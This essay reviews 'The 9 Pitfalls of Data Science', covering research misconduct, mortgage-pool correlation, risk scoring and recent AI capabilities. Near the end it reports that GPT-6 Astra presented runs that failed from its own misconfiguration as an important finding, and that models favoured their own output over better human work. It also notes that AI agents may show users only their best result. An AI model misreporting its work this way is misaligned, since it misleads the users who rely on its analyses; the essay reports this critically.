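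Retraction Watch's *Another retraction hits high-profile food researcher under fire* (2017) reported that by September 2017 BMC Nutrition had retracted the paper on regret, two other journals had corrected theirs, and the fourth had published an editorial note. According to one correction, the overall findings were unchanged. The authors disagreed with the retraction, and their lab said that a reanalysis supported the original findings.

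A year later the American Medical Association's journal JAMA retracted six of Wansink's other studies because he had not kept the original data, according to KAXE's *Cornell Food Researcher's Downfall Raises Larger Questions for Science* (2018). In the same month, Cornell concluded that he had committed scientific misconduct, including falsifying data, and he resigned. Wansink denied any fraud. The pizza papers are a clear case of torturing data, but his downfall involved much more than that.

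A theory also helps little if the researcher will not let it fail. When Wansink's prediction about price failed, he sent the student to look for another finding. Such a finding is easy to explain afterwards. Men might eat more in front of women to show off, but if they had eaten less, a researcher could have said they were trying to look restrained.

### Fooling yourself

The main scientific example in the chapter on fooling yourself is Theranos, which promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Ioannidis pointed out early on that the company had published almost no research that other scientists could check, but investors who wanted the technology to exist still put in hundreds of millions of dollars. They are a better example of self-deception than the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, because a jury found in 2022 that she had defrauded them.

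In his review for Chance, Robert called this chapter rather weak. He complained that it spends a lot of space on stories about winning at online poker, and suggested that some of the winnings may have come from compulsive gamblers playing with their families' savings. He also thought a personal story about Brazilian jiu-jitsu strayed far from data science. The complaint is reasonable. Poker can teach people to separate luck from skill, which is presumably why Cordes included it, but a chapter on wishful thinking needed examples of analysts fooling themselves with data.

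### When searching works

Some data science enthusiasts have argued that large datasets will bring the "end of theory" (Manson, 2023, *Theory and the Perils of Black Box Science*). Smith and Cordes are right to reject this, and people who build machine-learning systems share many of their worries. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) complained of "poor data hygiene" and a lack of statistical rigour in their own field.

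But methods that find patterns first have also had great successes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to do this from a large collection of known structures. In a 2020 competition, it had to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Most of its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

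AlphaFold and Google Flu Trends both had a theory behind them in a loose sense. Biochemists had good experimental grounds for thinking that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and DeepMind's researchers built knowledge of evolution and geometry into AlphaFold. For Google Flu Trends, the theory was that people with flu can be expected to search for flu remedies. In both cases someone had a reason to expect a pattern of some kind and left the computer to find the details.

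The difference is how stable the patterns were. The physics of proteins stays the same from year to year, but Google kept changing its search engine and the public kept changing what it searched for. Testing on held-out data cannot reveal a change that has not happened yet, as with the flu model, or a bias that those data share with the rest of the sample, as with the photographs. A useful theory therefore has to explain why a relation should continue to hold and under what conditions it would stop. This standard is stricter than the book's example about umbrellas and rain suggests.

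AI agents that write and run their own analyses make multiple testing a more pressing problem because each additional attempt takes so little effort. How often an agent shows its user only the best result depends on the model and its instructions. But software can log every analysis an agent runs, including the failures, and the user can then count the attempts and tighten the significance threshold to match.

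## Trusting mathematical models and computers

The book's third chapter, on worshiping math, warns against believing a theory because it comes with equations. This is compatible with the second chapter's advice to put theory before data, since an analyst can start with a theory and still go badly wrong. Robert, reviewing the book for Chance, nevertheless thought the third chapter looked like the perfect opposite of the second. The book's largest example, the subject of its closing chapter, is the Great Recession, which followed the collapse of the American mortgage market in 2007 and 2008.

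### The mortgage pools

Before the crisis, lenders often sold the mortgages they had issued. Banks bought them, pooled them by the thousand and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims were ranked. Holders of junior claims earned more interest but took the first losses, and holders of senior claims lost money only after the junior claims had been wiped out. Rating agencies gave many senior claims their top grade, AAA. Banks then gathered lower-ranking claims from many pools into new pools, called collateralised debt obligations, and sold ranked claims on those too. Many of these also received an AAA grade.

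The case for pooling rests on diversification, and the book reproduces a result about it by the economist Paul Samuelson. An investor divides her money among n investments with returns X₁ to Xₙ. The returns are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all have the same probabilities and that none carries information about another. The investor is risk-averse, so each extra dollar adds less to her utility, U, than the one before. If w₁ to wₙ are the shares of her money, which add up to 1, then her expected utility,

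E[U(w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)],

is highest when every share is 1/n.

The proof for two investments starts with any unequal split, such as 70:30. Because the investments are alike, 30:70 is exactly as good. An equal split always pays the average of what those two splits pay, and a risk-averse investor likes the average of two equally good gambles at least as much as either one. So 50:50 is at least as good as 70:30. The same argument works for more investments by averaging over every order of the shares.

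Robert found the equations mostly superfluous and the result rather obvious. He wrote that the chapter criticises the result by mocking the idea that mortgages are independent and identically distributed. Mortgages certainly aren't independent, but the proof above doesn't assume they are. It requires only that swapping one investment for another makes no difference, which can be true even of loans that all fail together. Equal shares may therefore still be the best choice, though they remove much less of the risk without independence.

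An example that is not from the book shows how much less. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. The standard deviation of the share that defaults is

√( p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ] ),

where p is the chance of default, n the number of loans and ρ the correlation between the defaults of any two loans. If defaults are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. If ρ is 0.3, it is about 12 points. Enlarging the pool to 10,000 loans cuts the first figure to 0.2 but leaves the second at about 12.

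The difference is even greater for a senior investor. Suppose that senior investors lose money only if more than 20 of the 100 loans default. If the loans are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. One way to get a correlation of about 0.3 is to give each loan a 1 per cent chance of default in nine years out of ten and a 41 per cent chance in the tenth, when house prices fall everywhere. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that senior investors lose money rises to about 1 in 10. Combining junior claims from many such pools would not help, because they would all fail in the same year.

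Every model makes some unrealistic assumptions, so it is useful to ask which conclusions depend on them. In this example, the expected share of defaults is 5 per cent whether or not defaults are independent, so a bank that wanted only that number could safely assume independence. But the chance of a senior loss, which the AAA grade was supposed to reflect, changes by a factor of several million.

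In practice, the rating agencies' models allowed for some correlation between defaults, but relied heavily on records from years when house prices were rising. In the example, an analyst with nine years of records has a 39 per cent chance of having seen no bad year, and in that case would conclude that 1 per cent of loans default, independently of one another. A viewpoint published by INFORMS (2009), a professional society for operations research, argued that any experienced credit manager would have recognised the mortgage data of the late 1990s to mid-2000s as an aberration, and criticised managers for feeling no need to understand their models or the data behind them.

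American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold guarantees on many of the senior claims. On the eve of the crisis, one of its executives said it was hard to imagine AIG "losing one dollar in any of those transactions". The executive was wrong. As the guaranteed claims lost value, AIG's contracts obliged it to hand over more cash than it could find. Smith quoted the remark to Mind Matters and added that AIG received a $180 billion federal bailout a year later. His total is about right, but the support came in stages. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion in September 2008, and by the following year it and the Treasury had committed a combined total of about $182 billion. That was the limit on the support, and the government eventually recovered its money with a gain of $22.7 billion.

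Robert pointed out that the chapter finds nearly every pitfall in the disaster. The exception is the second, putting data before theory, because he thinks the mortgage business had no data at all, only a theory cut off from the real world. He exaggerates, since lenders had plenty of data, but much of it came from unusually good years, which is an example of the first pitfall, using bad data. He is right about the second, though, and this is awkward for the book's central rule that theory should come before data. The designers of the mortgage pools stated in advance why they expected the senior claims to be safe, but having a reason did not protect them.

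The chapter also benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to find the assumption responsible once a model has failed. In 2006, someone applying the nine pitfalls would have found doubtful assumptions in many models, most of which never caused a disaster.

### Simulating a retirement

Robert thought that Smith and Cordes came close to worshiping computers in their own chapter on that pitfall, the fourth, by trusting a Monte Carlo simulation of the chance that retirees run short of money. A Monte Carlo simulation uses random numbers to play out an uncertain process many times. For retirement, the program draws a random investment return for each year, works out how much money is left, and repeats this for thousands of imaginary retirements to count how many run short.

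Someone has to decide what kind of returns the program draws. Suppose a woman needs her savings to double in 25 years, after inflation. If continuously compounded yearly returns are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points, she has a 23 per cent chance of falling short. If the average is 3 per cent, the chance is 47 per cent.

With 10,000 simulated lifetimes, chance adds a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points to the first figure. Simulating more lifetimes would reduce that error but could not show which average return is correct. Historical data cannot settle this either, because even a century of returns this variable leaves a standard error of 1.5 percentage points on the average. A record averaging 5 per cent is therefore quite compatible with a true average of 3 per cent.

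Robert thought simulation might be fine for bingo nights and poker tournaments. A programmer knows which cards are in a deck, but nobody knows the true probabilities of future share prices. That is a good reason to run the simulation with several assumptions and report all the results, but not to give up simulation. A planner who assumed a steady 5 per cent every year would expect the savings to grow about three and a half times and would see no risk.

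### Scoring defendants

The chapter on doing harm covers predictions that affect people who did not choose to rely on them. It warns about software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Robert agreed that such predictions are highly worrying and "just plain wrong", if only because the software is a black box. A defendant who cannot see how a program reached a score has little chance of correcting a mistake in it.

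The best-known program, COMPAS, bases its scores on defendants' answers to 137 questions, and its formula is private. Collins (2026) discusses its accuracy in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, a review of a book by two critics of such software. In pairs where one person was later arrested and the other was not, COMPAS gave the arrested person the higher risk score 64 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor call that only slightly better than a coin flip. Collins finds the comparison "kind of ridiculous", because the program ranks nearly two pairs in three correctly.

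But ranking pairs is easier than judging individuals. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and half of all defendants are later arrested, a program that ranks 64 per cent of pairs correctly will classify about 60 per cent of individuals correctly at the best cut-off, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A more damaging finding is that COMPAS predicts no better than a rule based only on age and prior offences, or than people with no expertise. If so, its long questionnaire and secret method give courts no extra accuracy.

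The news organisation ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Collins replies that this is inevitable when predictions are equally precise for two groups with different rates of rearrest. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B are rearrested. In both groups, the program flags 60 per cent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 per cent of those it flags are rearrested. It flags 500 people in group A, 200 of them wrongly, and 300 in group B, 120 of them wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people in group A who are not rearrested, compared with 17 per cent in group B.

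The gap could close if the program flagged a smaller share of the people later arrested in group A than in group B, or if its warnings were more often right for one group than for the other. Either change would treat the groups unequally in another way, so someone has to choose between kinds of fairness. The example also assumes that arrests accurately reflect behaviour. If the police watch one group more closely, they will make more arrests in that group for the same behaviour. A simple public rule based on past arrests would reproduce that bias just as a secret program would.

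Collins's main reply to critics of prediction is that human decisions are poor and biased too. He would prefer a simple, open rule, partly because people could then discuss which kind of unfairness to accept and apply their choice consistently. This is a strong argument for using some rule but a poor defence of COMPAS, since a much simpler rule predicts about as well.

It is hard to measure how well judges predict because, as with Wald's missing bombers, some of the evidence is unavailable. Records show how often released defendants were arrested again, but not how many jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released. COMPAS and non-experts predicted about equally well, but that does not show how COMPAS compares with judges, who may predict better or worse than non-experts.

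Weak predictions can still be useful where mistakes do little harm. In a competition that Collins describes, 160 teams used data from a large study of children to try to predict six outcomes in families' lives. The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variation in school grades, only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Collins estimates that a school able to help only a tenth of its pupils could use predictions that good to find close to 30 per cent of the neediest tenth, compared with 10 per cent if it chose at random. A court needs much better predictions than a school does, because an unnecessary jail term does far more harm than a few afternoons of unnecessary tutoring.

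### Computers since 2019

*The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* warns against trusting computers' output without checking it. In his December 2019 post for Oxford University Press, Smith made the stronger claim that algorithms have nothing "resembling human wisdom, common sense, or critical thinking". He compared them to Nigel Richards, who memorised the French Scrabble dictionary and twice won the French-language championship without knowing what the words meant. The book's warning does not depend on this claim about what computers can do, because even a very capable system may make mistakes that its users fail to notice.

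The claim about ability has not held up well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. No proof existed to be memorised, whereas Richards could win by memorising existing lists of words.

Medical diagnosis is closer to the everyday decisions Smith had in mind, because a doctor must choose what to ask and which tests are worth their cost. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult published cases. Doctors were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent without, as the Korean journalist 박 reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단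 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). On emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

The doctors were generalists, though, and hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The study was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). It is good evidence that a computer can work out a diagnosis, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a hospital.

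AI systems have also become good at forecasting political and economic events. *Data Looks Backward* (Brown, 2026) quotes a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that several models are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute last measured the superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison involves some extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935.

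A p-value that high implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals', so it does not show that the two teams are equal. But the professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the gap has narrowed considerably. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Brown distinguishes decisions that depend mainly on what will happen from those that depend on what people want, and this distinction saves part of Smith's argument. Brown would let a model do most of the work on the first kind, such as deciding how much stock a shop should reorder. Smith's example of accepting a job offer belongs at least partly to the second kind, since a forecast of the salary in five years does not show whether someone would enjoy the work.

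Smith's warning about unchecked output has held up better than his claim about computers' abilities. Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians accepted it because it had been checked. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. One took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

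Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which resembles the book's sixth pitfall, fooling yourself. Asking a model to check its own work may therefore be a weak check.

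*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the kind of error the book describes, from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The analysts in the sepsis study made a similar mistake.

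In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) uses almost the same word as Smith when he says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He means that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted. This is one critic's impression of one model, but it fits Epoch's finding that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

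People can still rely on a computer for a particular job after checking its work often enough. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
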